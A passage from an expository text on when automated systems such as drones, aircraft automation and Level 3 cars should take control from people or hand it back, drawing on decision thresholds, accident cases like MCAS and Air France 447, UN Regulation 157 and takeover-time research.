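- between 0.01 and 0.31, ask;
- above 0.31, take over.

Asking is therefore the best choice over a wide range, including the point where the drone would take control under the simpler rule. But the range shrinks as time runs out. If the delay makes the outcome −60, asking is best only between about 0.02 and 0.06. If the drone would hit the cable before anyone could answer, asking is never best.

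When the software's estimated probability only just reaches the threshold of 0.05, taking over will be wrong about 20 times for each time it is right. This is still worthwhile if each takeover is valued separately, but an operator who has lost control 20 times because of cables that weren't there may switch the function off, and then it cannot help with a real one. The value of −5 should include some of that loss, which is hard to estimate. The rule also relies on accurate probabilities. LookOut learned its probabilities from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, whereas a drone's designers will have very few real collisions to learn from.

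### Keeping control, overriding and agreeing

Horvitz's rule covers a single decision by the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) deals with a person and a machine that pass control back and forth to keep their total cost low. Its method, Flip-Team, has separate conditions for keeping control, a human override and an agreed transfer.

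Reduced to single numbers, it uses four quantities:

- D is how much more the rest of the job will cost under the machine than under the person;
- h is the person's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning their attention to the task;
- a is the machine's cost of switching;
- p is the probability that the person will actually step in when the machine has not asked them to.

The last column below uses the paper's switching costs, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, with p = 0.7.

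| Who has control | What happens | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The person keeps it | D + h + a > 0 | D above −0.5 |
| The person | Both agree to transfer it | Otherwise | D of −0.5 or less |
| The machine | The machine keeps it | D < h/p and D ≤ a/(1 − p) | D below 0.43 |
| The machine | The person overrides | D between h/p and a/(1 − p) | D from 0.43 to 0.67 |
| The machine | Both agree to transfer it | Otherwise | D above 0.67 |

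An override carries a penalty h and succeeds with probability p, so it is worthwhile when its expected benefit, p × D, exceeds h. An agreed transfer always succeeds but adds a further penalty a. Agreement raises the expected benefit by (1 − p) × D, so it is better than an override when this increase exceeds a.

If p is below h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here, an override is never the choice with the lowest penalty. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers should then alert the person or make switching easier. But the printed conditions seem to be wrong in this range. With p = 0.3, they prescribe an agreed transfer once D passes 0.29, although the transfer carries a penalty of 0.5 and so cannot be worthwhile until D passes 0.5.

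They tested the method on a simulated drone that moved only up and down and had to descend to a set height. The "human" was a second control program, which corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average costs were:

| Strategy | Cost | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |

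Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent lower than that of the human alone and 11 percent lower than that of the machine alone. The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 percent, which do not match these results. The poor result for the last strategy shows that calling in a person whenever performance drops can be worse than never switching.

Each run lasted only three seconds, too short for a real person to take control, understand the situation and hand control back. The simulation also gave the method the correct value of p at every step. The results show that the method can save a little when its inputs are right, but they provide almost no evidence about people. The model also never lets the machine take control without the person's agreement, so it can't be used to work out when a drone should pull away from a cable by itself.

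### Operators and robots that could both switch

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a robot with real operators. The operator could drive the robot with a joypad, or click on a point on the map and let it drive there by itself. In the mixed-initiative condition, either the operator or the robot's software could switch between these two levels of autonomy at any time.

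The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal route planner would achieve. If the robot fell too far behind for long enough, the software switched to the other level, whoever was driving. A first version with a fixed threshold switched too often in a pilot test to be practical. The next version did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably backing out of a tight spot.

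In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. The experimenters sometimes distracted them with a puzzle and sometimes added noise to the robot's sensors. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a university building, looking for stuffed animals that stood in for victims.

| | Operator drives throughout | Only the operator switches | Either can switch | Only the software switches |
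|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | Not tested | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Simulation: switches | Not tested | 10.4 | 13.6 (1.3 by the software) | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | Not tested |
| Real robot: switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 (3.4 by the software) | Not tested |

The simulation seems to favor letting either party switch, but the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. The building search did not have this flaw, and the advantage disappeared there. The only reliable time difference was that operators who could switch for themselves were faster than those who had to drive throughout.

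Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software's goal was still the middle of the room, so it detected no progress and took over. The operator then took control back, and the cycle could begin again. The switch counts fit this account. Operators made about 2.6 more switches than when the software could not interfere, nearly enough to reverse all 3.4 of the software's switches. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, though this could be because it stepped in more often when operators were already struggling.

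The operators knew who was driving because an alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announced each switch. But the software misidentified the purpose of the task, and announcing who holds control cannot correct that. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not help either, because reading a sign takes longer.

One remedy is to give the software more information about what the operator is doing. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics (2022)* describes a version that also uses information about the operator when deciding who should have control. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition (2023)* tries to predict which point on the map the operator is driving towards, since conflict typically arises when the operator has no way to give the software that destination.

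An easier remedy would be an interface for negotiating control, which the 2019 paper proposes. An operator could refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could override the refusal in an emergency. A button marked "not now" would have given the robot the information it needed about the hazard sign.

People may also get used to sharing control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people did the same simulated search five times. Half of the people worked with a robot that could switch control by itself, and their trust in it and sense of mutual understanding rose with practice. But the questionnaire measured whether they felt that they and the robot perceived each other's intentions accurately, not whether they actually did.

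### The first emergency use of Autoland

In October 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. Almost four hours later it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, that accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland. The system flies an aircraft to a suitable airport and lands it if the pilot cannot. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, but it also engages by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure.

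Garmin's Autoland was first used in an emergency on December 20, 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and they put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and flew there. Both pilots were conscious and decided to leave the system on.

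AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that a synthetic voice on the radio repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. Another pilot in the area then heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say on the emergency frequency that they had lost pressure. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft with no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. Autoland lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft flew home the next day.

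One of the King Air's pilots said on the radio that they could use only the emergency frequency. Another voice explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The crew could therefore either cancel Autoland and fly the aircraft themselves, or leave it on and let it keep broadcasting that they were incapacitated.

Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, defended its crew, pointing out that the pilots were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the loss of pressure, and that Garmin's system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". Under US rules, the pilot in command may depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The company said that the pilots watched the system throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

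The defence explains convincingly why the pilots left Autoland on, but it is less convincing about their readiness to take over. The flight manual describes the system only in outline and does not mention that it cannot perform a go-around. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, the pilots would have had to realize, close to the ground, that the system would not climb away. The Air Current judges that investigators would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for a bad outcome, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system.

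Autoland is also certified for a narrower use than the crew made of it. The manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA says that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too. Because regulators assumed that nobody else could fly the aircraft, they accepted lower reliability than they require of an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings and a healthy crew in the same emergency would fail once in 10,000. Autoland would be far safer than an unconscious pilot, but a healthy crew that left it on would be ten times more likely to have an accident.

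Autoland was probably right to engage under Horvitz's rule. A loss of pressure at 23,000 feet can disable a crew quickly, and a missed takeover could kill everyone on board. The problem came afterwards, when the system had no way to use good evidence that the pilots were awake. Its announcements misled controllers about the crew's condition, and the pilots could correct this only on a frequency that the tower might not have been using for them.

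Garmin could let Autoland keep flying while conscious pilots use the radio normally, and add a button that changes the announcement to "crew responding, automatic landing in progress". Garmin designed the controls partly to stop frightened passengers from interfering, and a pilot short of oxygen can feel capable while making serious mistakes. These are good reasons to make the landing harder to cancel, but not strong reasons to restrict the radio.

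Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. Their findings will affect many more crews. AVweb reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Autoland, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit. According to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, the event was still the only recorded use of the system in a real emergency, so nobody yet knows how often it will take over from pilots who are able to fly.

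### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes control from pilots who may be unconscious, but only for a few seconds. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant that will still avoid the ground.

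The transfer has three stages:

1. Two arrow-shaped marks appear on the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other as the time left runs out.
2. If the pilot does not pull away before they meet, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it.
3. Once the flight path is clear of the ground, the system gives control back.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright. The magazine also reports an earlier case in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL says that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and that the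 system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes.

These figures come from the organizations that built the system, and they do not include needless activations. Still, it is hard to attribute the individual rescues to anything else, because an unconscious pilot would not have pulled up.

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, states as a design rule that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. This rule seems to conflict with the threshold of 0.05, which would have the system act on a small suspicion, because Horvitz's four outcomes leave out the option of waiting and looking again. A fighter pilot diving at a target looks much like one who has passed out, until the moment a conscious pilot would pull up. As long as the system can still recover the aircraft, waiting adds almost no risk and removes most of the doubt. An aircraft with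 a less reliable map or a slower recovery would have to act sooner, and would be wrong more often.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) took partial control of an airliner without any of these stages. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep nose-up angles. When a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.

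The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. It could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the stabilizer from moving the nose down by pulling the control column back, but this did not stop MCAS. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then passed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had no reason to think another controller was moving the stabilizer, so they were in a worse position than the Interflug pilot at Moscow, who had at least switched on the autopilot's go-around mode.

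A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They cut the power to the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, but did not mention the stabilizer in their written report. The next crew therefore had neither Boeing's explanation nor their colleagues' experience to guide them.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash. In March 2019 another faulty reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Crews therefore need a way to undo what a system has already done, as well as knowledge that it exists.

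| | Auto GCAS | Autoland | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for acting | Flight path and terrain map | Button, inactive pilot or lost cabin pressure | One airflow sensor |
| What the manual told crews | What it does and how to override it | An outline | Nothing |
| Signal to the crew | Marks on the display before it acts | Screens and voice messages once it has engaged | None of its own |
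| How its control ends | It returns control when the danger has passed | It lands, unless someone cancels it | It stops after several seconds but can start again |

A warning before a machine takes over does not always help. The marks on an F-16's display let a conscious pilot pull up and keep control, but they are useless to an unconscious one. A more important difference between the F-16 and 737 systems is what happens when the machine is wrong. An F-16 pilot who did not need rescuing loses a few seconds, whereas the 737 crews had to fight a fault that kept returning and had no end condition they could recognize.

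Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the column. Regulators also required simulator training. The new limits would probably have saved both flights even if the crews had never heard of MCAS, because a single, limited push on the nose leaves pilots time to recover without first working out what caused it.

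## Handing control back when time is short

Auto GCAS returns control to an F-16 pilot once the danger has passed, but many other machines return it because they encounter a situation they cannot handle. In an urgent hand-back, the person must take over the task and deal with the emergency at the same time, with only seconds to prevent harm.

### Four stages of an urgent hand-back

Suppose the search drone loses its satellite positioning beside a cliff. It sounds a tone, shows "you have control" on the tablet, and drifts in the wind at 3 metres a second towards rock 24 metres away. The operator has eight seconds. These timings are invented:

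| Stage | What the operator does | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the signal | Looks up from the radio | 1 s |
| Taking the controls | Puts both thumbs on the sticks | 2.5 s |
| Understanding the situation | Works out that the drone is drifting left, towards the cliff | 9 s |
| Acting well | Steers away from the cliff without hitting the trees | 10.5 s |

Suppose a drone heading for a cliff hands control back to its operator, who takes the control sticks after 2.5 seconds but needs another second to work out where the drone is going. The drone hits the cliff, even though a log that recorded only the sticks would show a successful takeover.

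The second stage can come long before the third because taking the controls is the same movement every time, and the tone alone can prompt it. Understanding depends on the scene, so the operator has to find the drone, watch it long enough to see which way it is moving, and realise that it is not holding its position. Meanwhile, their thumbs are already on the sticks, and a wrong guess could push the drone towards the rock.

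People who have been monitoring a machine usually take over at a disadvantage, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Their attention drifts, and they learn less about the situation by watching than they would by doing the work. Their manual skills may also fade over time. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people software that helped with a navigation task and then made the software fail. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions, and Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from active to passive work.

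### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the speed readings began to disagree, and the autopilot disconnected. Less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

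The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" almost immediately, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigators. The first two stages of the hand-back therefore went well.

The crew could tell from the disconnection that they now had to fly. Messages on a screen showed that the automatic thrust control had stopped and that the flight computers had changed to "alternate law". All this happened because the computers had detected a disagreement between the airspeed readings, but no message showed that, so the crew had to work out the cause for themselves. They also had no indication that the aircraft was in steady flight and needed only small corrections.

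A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, so a change of law is a change of mode. In normal law, the A330's computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. Alternate law removes that protection, and the aircraft also rolls more directly in response to the stick. The copilot in the right seat pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

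The other copilot had mentioned the change of law within about 15 seconds of the disconnection, and the crew had also noticed that the airspeed readings were wrong. But neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which is to set a known pitch and thrust. The investigators' slides, BEA's *Final Report* (2012), list the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed with the procedure as a separate step in the sequence that led to the accident. A stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot referred to it.

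The pilots then became confused about who was flying. About 90 seconds after the disconnection, the copilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority. The copilot on the right took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned a few seconds later and had not seen this. About 40 seconds before the crash, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time when the one on the right said, "Go ahead, you have the controls." The two sticks on an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The computers add the two inputs unless one pilot holds down a priority button.

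The three-step exchange that flight instructors use would have settled who was flying. But the aircraft had stalled before the first silent exchange of control, and because neither copilot had recognized the stall, the procedure would probably not have saved it. A message that gave the cause of the disconnection might have helped more. BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases.

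Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so this hand-back did not make a crash inevitable. But neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. The automation had done nearly all of their high-altitude flying, and it handed control back when the flying was unusually hard.

### The takeover request in UN Regulation No. 157

Researchers have measured urgent hand-backs most thoroughly in cars. At Level 3 on the car industry's scale of automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that the driver must be ready to take over when the car issues a request. Drivers can therefore look away from the road, whereas airline pilots are supposed to keep watching their instruments.

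*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for one such system, automated lane keeping. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

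The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, it proceeds as follows:

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keep driving, show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and add a sound or vibration. Suspend films and other activities on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include a vibration, unless the car is stationary |
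| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, turn on the hazard lights and make the warning more urgent |
| Until the car stops | Slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stop in the safest place it can reach. The driver can still take over |
| After the car has stopped | Switch the system off and stay put until someone drives the car by hand |

After a severe failure, the car may skip the ten seconds and begin the manoeuvre immediately.

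The driver can override the system by steering or braking while holding the wheel. If they only take hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors, before it hands over control. The car keeps driving until the driver takes over in one of these ways, so either the car or the driver is always in control.

The confirmation that the system has switched off is weaker, because the car may give it simply by no longer displaying the symbol for automated driving. The car must also make a sound unless the request already included one. Pilots often miss a mode label that lights up, so some drivers will surely miss a symbol that disappears. The regulation does remove one source of confusion by forbidding the car to drop from automated driving into a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed.

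The car must also check throughout the journey that someone is there to respond. It makes a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, then makes a takeover request if the driver does not react within 15 seconds.

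A driver who fainted could therefore go 55 seconds before the car began to stop: 30 until the car detected the problem, 15 of warning and 10 of takeover request. That delay is acceptable only because the car is still driving competently. The checks also measure whether drivers are available, not whether they are aware of the traffic. Someone who blinks and turns their head while watching a film is available, but may not know that a motorcycle is overtaking.

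### Whether a clear signal and enough seconds are sufficient

It is tempting to conclude that a hand-back is safe if the signal is clear and the driver gets enough time. The argument has five premises:

1. The car recognizes that it needs the driver early enough to give the full warning.
2. The driver notices the signal.
3. The driver takes the controls before the time runs out.
4. By then, the driver understands the traffic around them.
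5. A driver who understands the situation responds well.

A car can request a takeover in time if it can foresee the event that requires one. If the system cannot operate beyond a certain motorway exit, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, or 36 metres a second, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, which is easy with a good map.

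A ten-second takeover request is too slow when a load has just fallen off a lorry. For a car travelling at 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors with a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds, so the request would end long after the collision. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to stop for a blocked lane, which takes about 130 metres when braking at 5 m/s². The car must still request a takeover when it detects an unplanned event such as this, but avoiding the collision cannot depend on the driver's response.

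The evidence for the second premise is good, at least in experiments. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the average takeover times from 129 studies. They compared conditions within studies, compared studies with one another, and then fitted a model that used both kinds of comparison. All three methods gave the same directions:

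| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A more urgent situation | Shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual request or none | Shorter |
| The driver has already had a takeover in the experiment | Shorter |
| The driver is holding a device such as a phone | Longer |
| The driver is doing another visual task | Longer |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found no consistent effect of age. Its result for signal type supports the regulation's requirement for a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal. The effect of practice is less reassuring, because people in a simulator who have just had one takeover expect another, whereas a driver on a motorway may go months before their first request.

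The third premise usually holds too. The average across the studies was about 2.7 seconds, well within the ten seconds that Regulation No. 157 allows. But the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20, and drivers differed within each condition. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

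Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together, so a condition that slows the typical driver also creates many more very slow ones. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If drivers had ten seconds to take over, about 0.3 percent would run out of time. If holding a phone raised the average to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 2.5, about 4.4 percent would run out of time, roughly 16 times as many.

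### How long awareness takes to return

The fourth premise is the weakest. Takeover time measures when the driver begins to respond, and Martens and Zhang stress that their analysis did not cover how well drivers then drove. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review by Liang (2025), reports Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers with more time generally take over later and perform better. With time to spare, drivers can look around first instead of having to grab the wheel immediately. A designer who tried only to shorten takeover times could therefore make hand-backs worse.

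A 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter measured awareness more directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. Each person then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated each car's speed relative to their own. People placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

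Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who looked up as soon as the request began would therefore have just about enough time to learn where the other cars were, but not how fast they were approaching. A driver who took four seconds to look up might not have learned either before the car began to stop. Real drivers can also hear traffic and may remember it from before they looked away, but the people in the laboratory had nothing else to do and knew what they would be asked. The study doesn't give an exact figure for the road, but it is strong evidence against the claim that a few seconds restore awareness.

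Later reviews have not produced a simple fix. A 2022 meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Weaver and DeLucia examined both the timing and the quality of takeovers. Other tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks such as reading that use the same abilities as driving. The evidence that short warnings impaired performance was weak. The kinds of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover made no difference, perhaps because drivers already short of time had to read it too. *When Context Dominates* gives a more hopeful account of requests that adapt to the driver, reporting that alerts matched to a driver's mental state have improved takeovers.

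Short warnings may still be unsafe, despite the weak result for warning time. Experiments differ in the traffic, the tasks and the measure of a good takeover, which makes a real effect hard to detect. The result does suggest that adding two seconds to every request would achieve less than designers might hope.

Air France 447 is a poor test of the fifth premise because the crew never understood what was happening. The case does show that automation can leave people with little practice at handling its rare failures. A driver who lets the car handle every motorway journey will get little practice at motorway driving, and is likely to have to take over in bad weather or roadworks.

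### Transfers that nobody meant to make

The argument also depends on a hand-back beginning with a request. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers, 12 of them Tesla drivers, who had owned cars with driver assistance for at least six months. Several of the 16 described getting control back without warning or by accident.

One driver said most of his transfers of control were accidental. He would tap the brake out of habit when entering a bend, which switched the system off. His car also checked that he was present by measuring the pressure on the steering wheel, so he rested an elbow on the armrest to keep up a steady pull. If something made him flinch and grab the wheel, the car treated this as a takeover. Another driver said the lightest touch of the brake pedal was enough to switch the system off.

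In such a car, a light pull on the wheel shows that the driver is present, and a stronger one takes over the steering. For hours, the driver has to pull hard enough to be detected but not hard enough to take over. At Moscow even a hard push did not free the stabilizer from the autopilot, but here a slight movement can release control that the driver wanted the car to keep. A driver who flinches at a passing lorry, for example, may take over for a moment without having decided to.

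Regulation No. 157 makes such accidents less likely in the cars it covers. A driver's steering must exceed a set force for a set time before it overrides the car. If the driver touches the brake with no hand on the wheel, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering in the meantime. A switch that turns the system off must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The steering threshold also applies to a driver who needs to swerve, which makes swerving harder. The regulation reduces this problem by lowering the threshold for a driver who seems to be watching the road.

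Deliberate hand-backs also worried some of the drivers. One said that at roadworks, where the lane markings ran out, her car would be "like, nope, your turn". Another said the system would switch itself off at a sharp bend on a country road if it could not see around the corner, and thought an inattentive driver could go over a cliff. But one driver found every hand-back predictable because she could always tell what information the car was missing.

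Perry and Ammari cannot show how often any of this happens, because their sample was small and partly recruited on social media, and because people remember frightening moments better than dull ones. Most of these cars also had Level 2 systems, whose drivers must watch the road all the time. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171, covers these systems, and its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, describes them as performing only parts of the driving task. A manufacturer can argue that a driver who is already in charge needs no ten-second warning. That is correct as a division of responsibility, but it relies on people staying alert while they have almost nothing to do, which one of the drivers found exhausting.

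### A fallback that does not need the driver

If some drivers will always be too slow to take over, the machine should be able to reach safety without them. Nobody's life then depends on the driver's response to a takeover request, which becomes a way to continue the journey.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, gives credit for "controllability", the chance that a driver can react in time to prevent harm. For autonomous vehicles, the paper would replace this with "transferability", the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state. The vehicle must complete the switch before the fault becomes dangerous and without creating a new hazard. A test would record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach safety,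 and where it stopped. It would also report the probability of success, with a confidence interval and the conditions under which it holds.

This is a better basis for a safety claim than an average takeover time, because a manufacturer can reproduce the same failure thousands of times in tests but can test a driver's first surprise only once.

A fallback can still fail, since the fault that triggers the handover request may also have damaged the car's brakes or sensors. Stopping is also dangerous if the car is in a fast lane. Regulation No. 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Drivers might also respond more slowly once they know that the car will act without them. That would be a nuisance to other traffic, but it is much less serious than a car depending on a driver who isn't ready.

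An aircraft cannot pull over, but it could hold a safe state for a while. If the A330's computers had kept the pitch and thrust they were using before the airspeed readings failed, they would have done roughly what pilots are supposed to do under the procedure, and the crew could have started diagnosing the problem in level flight. This would not work in every failure, since the old settings soon become wrong in a climb or a storm. Even 30 seconds would have helped here, because the first harmful pull on the stick came within moments after the autopilot disconnected.

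New international rules take a similar approach. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a framework for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent person. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, distinguishes systems that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that do not. A system that relies on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

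The framework comes in two legal forms, and neither takes effect everywhere at once:

- The global technical regulation is in place, but each country must bring it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, a country may adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it cannot.
- UN Regulation No. 185, which would let participating countries recognize one another's approvals, is still a draft. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

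The new rules also change how a manufacturer shows that a hand-back is safe. In *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits hand-backs in one respect, since ten seconds is generous for a driver watching the road but too short for one holding a phone. But outsiders will find it much harder to check an argument that a particular car gives its drivers long enough than to check a fixed limit with a stopwatch.

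The drafters left open how the fallback might differ between cars with and without a fallback user. A working paper from April, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), recommended removing a passage on these differences because the experts had not fully explored them. They are likely to matter most after the car has stopped. A driver in the seat can look around, recover their awareness and drive away, while a car with nobody at the wheel may have to ask remote staff for help and wait in the road for an answer.

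## Handing a task to a person who may not answer

A driverless car that asks remote staff for help has to wait until somebody answers. Its request may reach the right screen and still get no reply because the person there is away from the desk or busy helping other cars. Resending helps if the link lost the message, but it does little if the person has no time to read it.

Suppose the search drone detects a heat source just outside the agreed area and asks to investigate, but the operator doesn't reply. They may have decided against it and assume that silence makes this clear. They may have no objection and see no need to type. Or they may be on the radio and not have seen the request. The drone can't tell from the silence which of these is true.

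The person and the machine have to agree in the briefing on what silence will mean, because they cannot settle it once the person fails to answer. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

| What silence means | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The action is dangerous or hard to undo | The drone does not drop its only emergency radio |
| Yes | The action is cheap and easy to reverse | The drone flies a blurred strip again |
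| Ask someone else | The decision needs a person | The drone sends a possible sighting to the ground team's leader |

Silence does not count as accepting a handover, even when it lets the drone act. The request should also state what the drone will do if nobody answers, and when, for example "Returning to strip 13 in 60 seconds unless you approve the detour." A "wait" button would help too, because a person can press it in a second to tell the drone that they have seen the request and are thinking about it.

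### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in their own office. In 2000, their Electric Elves project gave about ten members of a research group a software assistant each. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found volunteers to give presentations, coordinating through Tambe's STEAM rules. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, the project was meant to study coordination among software agents. The question of when an assistant should decide for itself came up unexpectedly once people were using the system.

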